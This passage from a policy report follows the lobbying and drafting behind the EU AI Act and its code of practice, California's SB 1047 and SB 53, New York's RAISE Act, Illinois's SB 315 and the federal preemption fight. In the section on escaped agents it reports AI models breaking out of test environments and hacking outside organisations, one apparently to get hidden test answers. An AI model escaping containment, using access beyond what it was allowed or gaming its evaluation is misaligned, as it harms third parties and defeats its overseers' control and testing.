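They do show how the company's public and private positions compared. In May 2023, the same month he asked the Senate for a licensing agency, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He withdrew the threat within days. In OpenAI's defense, its paper predated ChatGPT and concerned a much weaker model than the ones it wanted governments to license. OpenAI also told TIME that it supported the Parliament's new category of "foundation models", which carried fewer duties than the high-risk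 class. Both that position and its licensing proposal spared the products OpenAI was already selling.

Microsoft changed its position more clearly, and by mid-2023 it publicly favoured licences for highly capable models. Google was consistent in opposing new burdens on model developers in Brussels and a new agency in Washington.

### What the lobbying registers show

Schyns found that members of the European Parliament had recorded 1,012 meetings about AI with 551 different lobbyists by mid-January 2023. Google had 28 of them, the consumer organisation BEUC 18, Microsoft 14 and European Digital Rights 11. Companies and trade associations accounted for 56% of the meetings, and academics, think tanks and civil society for about a quarter.

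These numbers are incomplete, probably more so for some groups than for others. Only the members in charge of a bill had to report meetings, and some did so only after Corporate Europe Observatory contacted them. Members' assistants, who often write the amendments, did not have to report any. National diplomats in the Council, where model developers got most of what they wanted in 2022, did not have to report meetings either. The count also includes meetings on every subject connected with AI, and a half-hour introduction counts the same as a detailed negotiation.

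The spending figures are even less specific. In September 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl put the technology industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying at €113 million, up about 16%. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech’s last-minute blitz is further diluting the AI Act* also cites the figure. These sums are companies' own estimates for the EU's Transparency Register and cover lobbying on all EU matters, including competition and privacy law, so they don't show how much any company spent on the AI Act.

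Money did not always decide the outcome. Politico, as summarised by NEWS.am, described FLI as effective in Brussels and reported that it had won some arguments against Google and Microsoft. FLI had an advantage because it had worked on the gap for more than a year before ChatGPT made the gap obvious.

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the three governments

The position Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023 would have required developers of foundation models to assess risks, prevent illegal output and disclose whether they had trained on copyrighted material. About two weeks later, 150 European companies warned in an open letter that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and "technological sovereignty". Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* names three people who started the letter: René Obermann, the chair of Airbus; Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, a venture investor; and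 Cédric O, a former French digital minister. Zu Fürstenberg's fund had just invested in Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that April. O co-founded Mistral and led its lobbying.

Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha, both small and European, argued that strict rules on models would leave the market to the Americans. Google could not make that argument. Aleph Alpha had money from the German companies SAP and Bosch. In October, French, German and Italian officials met technology companies to discuss industrial cooperation, and Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, then called for "innovation-friendly regulation" that included general-purpose AI.

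At a meeting on 9 November, government representatives unexpectedly opposed any rules for foundation models. The Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). Ten days later the press obtained a joint paper in which France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023) reported. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) added that there would be no sanctions at first. Under the proposal, according to Fortune (2023), the Act would cover the ChatGPT app if someone used it for a high-risk purpose, but not the GPT-4 model underneath.

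France's reversal is the best evidence of what Mistral achieved. In spring 2022, when Cédric O was still digital minister and nearly all the developers were American, France proposed duties for general-purpose systems. Eighteen months later, O worked for Mistral, a new French developer, and France opposed such duties. France was chairing the Council in spring 2022 and was supposed to broker a compromise, so the proposal may not have reflected its own wishes, but the timing of the reversal is hard to explain without Mistral.

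Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said publicly that the law should regulate applications and not the technology beneath them, and the company sought the same thing in private. Its appeal to European independence looked weaker in February 2024, when it announced a partnership with Microsoft and released a top model without public weights. Several members of the European Parliament complained that they had made concessions to a European champion that turned out to have an American partner.

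### The December 2023 compromise

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. The deal has two tiers of rules for general-purpose models. The first requires every developer of such a model to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission later set 10^23 operations as a rough lower limit for this tier.

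The upper tier covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. Their developers must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Commission's AI Office can add a model trained with less computation if it considers it equally dangerous. In December 2023, only GPT-4 and perhaps one or two other models were above the threshold. By May 2026 there were about 18, according to Epoch AI estimates reported by CSIS.

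Developers who release a model's weights under a free licence are exempt from the lower tier's documentation duties, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. The exemption does not apply in the upper tier. Mistral's 2023 models were far below the threshold for that tier. Meta's largest Llama model of 2024, which anyone could download, took nearly 4 × 10^25 operations to train and was above it.

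| Party | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FLI | Original developers should carry duties | Won |
| FLI | Outside assessment before sale | Lost; developers may evaluate their own models |
| Google and Microsoft | No duties on models as such | Lost, though most high-risk duties fall on companies that apply the models |
| OpenAI | General-purpose models not high-risk by default | Won |
| France, Germany and Italy | Codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first | Partly won: a voluntary code, but binding duties and, from 2026, fines |
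| Mistral | Freedom for smaller and open models | Mostly won, below 10^25 operations |

Safety advocates won more here than in any other contest of 2023, because a binding law now required the developers of frontier models to look for catastrophic risks. But the four upper-tier duties are broad. The Act requires a developer to assess systemic risk without specifying which tests to run or what level of danger is too high, so much of the dispute moved to the document that would fill in those details.

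### The code of practice

The Act lets developers show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The Commission appointed independent experts to write it, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part from September 2024. Yoshua Bengio, a leading safety advocate, helped write the detail of the law as chair of the group on technical ways to reduce risk, while the developers had separate workshops with the drafters.

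In a confidential paper of early 2025, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes the paper in arguing that large companies weakened the code. The third draft, in March 2025, removed large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that every upper-tier developer must assess and made it one to consider. Four risks stayed compulsory: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The groups concerned with present harms had helped to get models into the Act, but they had less influence over which risks developers had to assess.

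The final code, published in July 2025, still requires developers in the upper tier to use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. Companies complained that this went beyond the Act. Bengio replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". FLI had wanted outside assessment to be a condition of sale, and the code came closer to that than the Act did, although the developer initially decides whether an exception applies. The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harm to someone's health, rights or property.

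OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. A few days earlier, Mistral had joined other European companies in asking the EU to postpone the Act's main duties for two years, so its signature suggests that it wanted more time but could accept the rules. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but rejected those on transparency and copyright. That choice is consistent with Elon Musk's long-standing warnings about AI, and it also spared xAI the promises about training data. Companies that do not sign are still bound by the Act and must prove their compliance another way.

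### Delays for uses, enforcement for models

The duties on models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In the meantime it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify EU technology law. The part on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, The National Law Review reported that month.

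Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) traces the wider package to the lobbying messages of large technology companies, which had help from the Trump administration. Similarities between the texts do not prove that the lobbying caused the changes, and European manufacturers and several governments had also asked for more time. The delays reversed the Commission's 2021 plan, which regulated uses of AI and left out models. By August 2026, developers of the largest models faced enforcement, while sellers of hiring software had another 16 months to comply.

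Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, require access to them and restrict their sale in the EU. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates frontier models. In May five members of the Parliament from several parties had warned that the AI Office's resources did not match its tasks. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that the office was adding 38 people.

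The office and its outside evaluators had also struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos, which can find thousands of software vulnerabilities. This reflects badly on Anthropic, which signed the code and has long argued that powerful models should pass safety tests. The US government may have caused some of the difficulty, since CSIS notes that on 12 June Washington barred non-citizens from using Mythos.

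The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that they covered security, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in a speech that one subject was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

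### The escaped agents and the research exemption

Virkkunen had a recent example in the break-in at Hugging Face. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face to get the hidden answers to the test they were taking. Ten days later Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three outside organisations during testing. OpenAI reported its incident to the AI Office as well as to the public. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the Parliament, complained that he and his colleagues had learned of it "from a corporate blog".

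OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the requests public in October. The Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that officials were still assessing the replies. The Commission has not accused either company of breaking the law.

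The companies' best defence is probably the Act's exemption for research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks it plainly covers both incidents. He told Euronews, in remarks that Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reproduces, that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say a developer has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. An anonymous Commission official accepted that the office would not police testing itself, but argued that the Act applies once a model gets out and affects the EU market, much as a laboratory accident becomes a public matter when a virus escapes.

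Scannell's argument fits the wording of the exemption better for a model that has not yet been sold, because a developer does not place a product on the market by losing control of it. The Commission's case is stronger if the model was already on sale, because the developer then has a continuing duty to assess and reduce its risks. Its case may therefore be stronger for Sol, which OpenAI was offering as its flagship in July, than for the unreleased model that escaped with it. The Commission's theory also requires an effect in Europe. Hugging Face has customers there, but in October the Commission was still asking whether the incidents had affected any organisation based in the EU, so its case against Anthropic is less certain.

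Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach but may not require a developer to report the next one. Safety advocates see this as a serious gap because they fear that a model could escape before its developer has decided to sell it, and the legislators of 2023 wrote most of the law to apply from the moment of sale.

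## California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

SB 1047, which the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024, would have imposed duties on developers before they started training a model, whereas most duties in the EU's AI Act apply later. According to CSIS, even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted milder laws, and OpenAI, which opposed Wiener's bill, supported the Illinois law.

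### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) applied to a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing at cloud market prices. It also applied to anyone who fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

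Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build a way to shut it down, and write a safety plan. The plan had to describe how the developer would test for dangerous abilities, how it would account for changes others might make to the model, and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish the plan, with trade secrets and security details removed.

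The bill required developers to test, before release, whether a model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The main examples were mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from crimes an AI committed with little supervision. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model. After release, the developer had to undergo a yearly outside audit, submit a yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior executive, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers did not need the state's permission to train or release a model, so the bill was much weaker than the licensing requirement Sam Altman had requested from the US Senate in 2023.

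Two models show which developers the bill would have covered. Epoch AI estimates cited by CSIS put the training of xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, above 10^26 operations, and the computing almost certainly cost more than $100 million. Under the bill, xAI would have had to publish a safety plan before the training run, test the model before release, hire an auditor every year and report incidents to the state attorney general. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took nearly 4 × 10^25 operations, so the bill would have placed no requirements on Meta for that model, although anyone could download it.

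Only the attorney general could sue under the bill's enforcement section. A developer faced a civil penalty if its violation had caused death, injury or loss of property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the training computation for a first violation and 30% for later ones, which meant maximums of at least $10 million and $30 million for any newly trained model the bill covered. The attorney general could also seek damages, or a court order before any harm occurred. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its safety plan, whether it had followed the plan, and how the plan compared with its rivals' plans.

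A new Board of Frontier Models would have had nine members, including experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, one member from the AI industry and one from the open-source community. None could have had a financial interest in a company the board regulated. An existing state agency would have written binding rules for auditors, issued safety guidance and updated the number of operations that triggered the law, all subject to the board's approval. Neither body could have lowered the $100 million floor.

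### Who lined up on each side

Three groups sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped develop it and lobbied for it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the political arm of the organisation behind the 2023 extinction statement. Economic Security California Action campaigns against concentrated economic power, and probably cared more about CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups whose planning would have begun under the bill.

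Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies supported the bill. In September 2024, over 100 entertainers, including Mark Ruffalo and Jane Fonda, urged Newsom to sign it. Elon Musk called it "a tough call" but said California should probably pass the bill. His company xAI would have had to comply, which makes his support more credible than a bystander's, though the bill would have burdened his rival OpenAI just as much.

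The bill's opponents included OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. Several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, also opposed it, and some took the unusual step of asking a governor of their own party to veto it. Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is".

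Critics of SB 1047 pointed out that one of its supporters, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety testing and might have profited from mandatory audits. He gave up his stake during the campaign. If commercial motives discredit an argument, that applies to some of the bill's supporters as well as its opponents, so it is more useful to compare each side's claims with the bill's text.

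### The claims and the text

Y Combinator organised a letter claiming that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. That summer's drafts of the bill required an executive to certify a model's risks under penalty of perjury, but perjury means knowingly swearing to something false, so an honest failure to foresee misuse would not have been a crime. On its website, a16z made the more defensible claim that someone who misrepresented a model's capabilities to the state could go to jail.

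Wiener called the jail claim "categorically false". a16z (2024) conceded in its formal reply to him that perjury requires a deliberate act, but argued that executives would have to swear to guesses about the size of future harms and might face prosecution for leaving one out. That was a reasonable complaint about the drafting. In August legislators replaced the sworn certificate with an ordinary signed statement, and the final bill contained no criminal penalties.

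The claim that the bill would ban open models also began with a real defect. Someone who publishes a model's weights cannot switch off other people's copies, and a16z pointed out that the July definition of a full shutdown was not limited to models under the developer's control. The final text added that limit but still made developers responsible for the risk that others would misuse a published model, including by modifying it. This would have changed little for harmless models, but it could have outlawed the open release of a model able to help build a biological weapon if someone removed its safeguards, which was largely the purpose. The wording also left a gap because, read literally, it counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative of the original only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, and removing safeguards costs far less.

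Start-ups were a16z's main concern. The firm argued that the $100 million floor was almost meaningless because many AI start-ups had raised more than that, but the floor applied to the computing cost of a single model, not to a company's total funding or spending. The firm also counted three existing models, including Llama 3.1 405B, that exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations, and predicted that there would soon be three times as many. But that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. The firm was right that the July draft set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, and legislators then added the $10 million minimum.

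a16z also claimed that developers would have to prove their models could not possibly be used for dangerous purposes. The journalist Garrison Lovely points out in *Lies and deception* that the draft required "reasonable assurance" and expressly said this did not mean certainty. Legislators later lowered the standard to "reasonable care".

The supporters had the stronger case in these arguments about the text, but the text changed during the debate. Several of the opponents' complaints were fair when they made them but out of date by the final vote.

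In its letter of 21 August opposing the bill, OpenAI (2024) avoided the details and argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because weapons risks are a matter of national security and different state laws would slow innovation. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", as PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* reported. As federal alternatives, OpenAI listed voluntary commitments, an executive order, and bills to support a testing institute, research and education. None of these would have made a developer liable for a catastrophe. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, publicly criticised the company for opposing the bill after Altman had called for regulation.

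### What Anthropic changed

In its first letter, dated 23 July, Anthropic (2024) opposed the bill as it stood but promised support if legislators made every change it wanted. It wrote that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risk, but that nobody yet knew which safety measures worked. It therefore argued that the state should make companies publish safety plans and tell the truth about them, let the companies decide what the plans contained, and hold them liable if a poor plan contributed to a disaster.

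| Anthropic's request in July | Final text |
|---|---|
| Before any harm, enforce only publication, honesty and adherence to the plan, plus imminent catastrophic threats | Mostly granted for penalties; the attorney general could still seek court orders to enforce any duty |
| Make the quality of the plan a factor in liability | Granted |
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Granted, but another agency and the new board received some of its powers |
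| Remove references to perjury | Granted |
| Remove a rule on uniform prices for computing and AI models | Granted |
| Remove identity checks on large cloud customers | Refused |
| Allow 15 days, not 72 hours, to report an incident | Refused |
| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower protections | Refused |

On 21 August Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that Anthropic now believed the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain (Anthropic, 2024). He listed the company's remaining concerns about audits and early court orders, and did not ask Newsom to sign. Anthropic still expressed more support than OpenAI, Google or Meta would. Its position followed from its stated belief that serious misuse might be one to three years away.

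The amendments also served Anthropic's commercial interests, because they removed a specialist regulator and most penalties for unsafe conduct that had not yet hurt anyone. Anthropic's case for deterrence is reasonable for a disaster whose damages a company can pay. It is weaker when the damages far exceed the company's assets, since the company then bears only part of the cost, and weakest for an AI takeover, after which there might be no courts to hold the company liable.

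### Votes, polls and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. After the summer's lobbying and amendments, the Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 on 28 August and the Senate approved the final version by 30 to 9 the next day, according to a reference page on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. In a letter to the Assembly's speaker, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the flexibility added by the August changes but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct".

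Polls from the two sides gave opposite results. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found in late August that 70% of Californians supported the bill and 13% opposed it. Its question described safety tests and liability for developers that had not taken appropriate precautions, and mentioned no costs. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favour and 46% against. Its respondents first read that a new agency would decide how companies could develop AI, that small start-ups might owe tens of millions of dollars in fines, and that companies might leave the state. The chamber's description was less accurate, since the bill placed no duties on a firm that could not afford a $100 million model. Neither poll shows much about what Californians would have thought after hearing both cases, and few had probably heard of the bill.

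Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe and might have to act alone. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Small specialised models could be just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill might give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system.

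His first objection would justify covering more models, and his second would justify regulating uses, as the EU first planned to do. Neither explains why he signed a law a year later with the same threshold of 10^26 operations and no test of how people use the model. The later law required much less of developers, and that difference probably mattered more to him than the threshold. He also opened his message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

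### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from academic experts, who in June 2025 recommended transparency, third-party evaluation and whistleblower protection. Wiener built a new bill, SB 53, around the recommendations on transparency and whistleblowers. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

In SB 53, his 2025 successor to SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener gave up the earlier bill's shutdown requirement, duties on cloud operators, ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, liability provisions and Board of Frontier Models. Legislators added mandatory outside evaluation in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, according to CSIS. Developers now only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. The main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.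 They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new model, and they must report critical incidents within 15 days, the period Anthropic had asked for in 2024. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and it keeps the proposed public computing cluster, CalCompute, only as a planning exercise.

The state's most important remaining power is to fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. This makes the kind of voluntary promise companies made in Seoul enforceable for as long as it stays in the framework. A company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so such a rule would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its pledge about safeguards in February 2026.

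Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before the final votes. OpenAI did not formally oppose it, but in August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI had done both, so its proposal could have exempted it from most new state obligations. Technology trade associations opposed the bill, and a16z criticised it for adding to a patchwork of state laws.

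### OpenAI's subpoenas

That same August, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode (formerly Encode Justice), which had sponsored SB 53. Calvin made the subpoena public in October, after Newsom had signed the law. He said OpenAI had demanded his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, and he accused the company of using its lawsuit against Musk to intimidate critics during the debate over the bill. Encode said Musk did not fund it.

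In reply, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, pointed to a brief Encode had filed supporting Musk's request that a court stop OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company. Kwon said it was reasonable to ask who paid for such interventions and whether Musk was coordinating them. He also said that deputies often deliver legal papers and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53.

Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about Encode's funding and its contacts with Musk, but not for why OpenAI needed messages about a state safety bill. It also fits poorly with the subpoena to the Midas Project, a small watchdog that had filed nothing in the case. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI wanted a record of everyone the group had spoken to about the company's restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices. At least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI received subpoenas.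 Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". The known facts do not prove that OpenAI meant to influence the vote on SB 53, but answering a subpoena is a far greater burden for a group with a handful of employees than for OpenAI.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and to cheaper ones made by distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's output. Anthropic took no formal position, but its co-founder Jack Clark complained that the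 bill was too broad and could expose smaller companies to large fines for technical violations, although the bill's thresholds already excluded nearly all small companies.

A New York governor can sign a bill on condition that the legislature later amends it, and Governor Kathy Hochul used this power to bring RAISE close to California's law before signing it in December. Legislators agreed to remove the ban on release and the rule for distilled models, replace the cost threshold with a revenue threshold of $500 million, and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The final version also lacked the outside evaluation and whistleblower protections that had appeared in earlier ones. In exchange, New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, gained an office to oversee developers, and added loss of control to the risks developers must manage. OpenAI and Anthropic both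 welcomed the result while calling for a federal law. The bill's author, Assemblymember Alex Bores, later became the first target of an industry super PAC when he ran for Congress.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The House had passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to anintent.pages.dev (2026), which cites NBC News. Particle News lists OpenAI and Anthropic as supporters, while trade groups objected to the bill's liability risks, the lack of settled standards and the effects on open-source work.

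Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. From January 2028, large developers must hire an auditor each year and publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report. Under the Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. The auditor must see unredacted documents, though the developer may require that they be viewed only at its own offices. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. This partly fills the gap in the EU's law for models that are not yet on sale.

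*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audits check whether a company has followed the law and its own framework. An auditor could therefore report that a company had faithfully carried out a weak plan. SB 1047's auditors would also have examined whether the developer had taken reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, which is harder to assess but more useful to know.

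| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE (New York, as amended) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations and $100m in computing | 10^26 operations; main duties above $500m in revenue | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Main duties | Safety plan, shutdown capability, no release at unreasonable risk | Published framework and model reports | Similar to SB 53, plus a filing with the state | Similar to RAISE, plus whistleblower protections |
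| Outside audit | Yearly | Disclose any outside evaluation | Disclose any outside evaluation | Yearly from 2028 |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1m | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Sought an alternative way to comply | Welcomed the signed law | Supported |
| Anthropic | Benefits "likely" exceed costs | Endorsed | Welcomed the signed law | Supported |

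Lawyers disagree about how uniform the result is. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory model, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging patchwork. The definitions are nearly the same, but the deadlines and paperwork differ, which is a nuisance for companies of this size but hardly a serious obstacle. Legislators told Capitol News Illinois that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so the laws may work as a national standard unless Congress overrides them.

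OpenAI's support for SB 315 is hard to reconcile with its 2024 letter. Illinois, like California before it, asks state officials to oversee biological, chemical and nuclear risks, which OpenAI had said only federal agencies should handle. The company could answer that three similar laws no longer amount to a patchwork, but if national security had been its main objection, it should have opposed this law too. The likelier explanation is that SB 315 costs companies much less. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to the law's main duties. Under SB 1047, a company that spent $1 billion on computing for one model could have faced a $100 million penalty.

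Liability remains unsettled. SB 315 gives injured people no new right to sue, though it does not affect their existing rights. A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, 2026), would shield a developer from liability for critical harms it had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety plan and a transparency report. The developer could also meet the publication requirement by accepting the EU's safety rules or signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had proposed much the same alternatives to Newsom.

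The newer laws also define a reportable incident more narrowly. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had 72 hours to report a model that acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Illinois requires a report on loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. That would exclude the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, in which nobody was hurt. A separate category covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only when the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

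## The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws

Congress could override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois with a single statute, because federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Since May 2025, technology companies and the Trump administration have sought such an override, known as preemption, through a budget bill, a defence bill, an executive order and a list of recommendations to Congress. An alliance of Democrats, populist Republicans, state officials and safety advocates has opposed each attempt.

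### One rule or fifty

AI developers sell the same model in many states and would rather follow one set of rules than several. Donald Trump made the industry's case in his executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that fifty regulatory regimes make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, and that some state laws reach beyond their own borders. The second argument is stronger. No company trains a separate model for New York, so legislators there in effect write rules for Texans, who cannot vote them out. S&P Global reports that the Evans-Langworthy letter, which objects to several state laws, calls New York a "de facto national regulator" because of its RAISE Act.

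Evidence for the size of the burden consists mostly of counts of laws and bills. States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to figures from the tracking firm MultiState cited by S&P Global. In mid-2025, Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reported nearly 1,000 bills still pending. But these totals count a ban on fake nude images the same as an audit requirement, and Trump's order does not estimate compliance costs. For frontier developers the cost is probably small because the three frontier laws are so similar, and the laws' main duties do not apply to start-ups. The argument that state laws are a burden is stronger for a small firm that sells hiring software in thirty states, each with its own rules on bias testing and notices to applicants.

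Safety advocates came to depend on the states because Congress had passed no AI safety law. Most of them would prefer a national law, since a model that escapes in California endangers people everywhere. But the state laws are the only American statutes that require frontier developers to plan for a catastrophe, and giving them up for a promise of federal action would be risky, because every such bill since 2023 has died in Congress.

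The effect of preemption depends on what Congress would put in place of the state laws. A moratorium stops states from enforcing their laws without replacing them. If Congress had passed one covering Illinois's outside audits, frontier developers would have had no audits. Preemption tied to a federal standard would replace the Illinois audit with a federal one. The standard can be a ceiling, which bars states from requiring more, or a floor, which overrides only weaker state laws. Companies want a ceiling because a floor would still leave them with up to fifty sets of stricter rules.

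### The moratorium in the budget bill

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, suggested a pause on state AI laws at a hearing in May 2025. Sam Altman testified there that he found it hard to imagine complying with fifty different sets of rules. House Republicans then put a ten-year moratorium into Trump's budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill, and the House passed it that month before much opposition had formed. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the package, later said she would have voted no had she known it contained the moratorium, as Woolf recounts in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*.

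Republicans could pass a budget bill in the Senate without any Democratic votes, but such a bill can include only measures that affect federal spending or revenue. A plain ban on state laws does not. Cruz's committee therefore made the ten-year ban a condition of funding in its 5 June text, attaching it to $500 million in new money for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays for internet connections in places that lack them.

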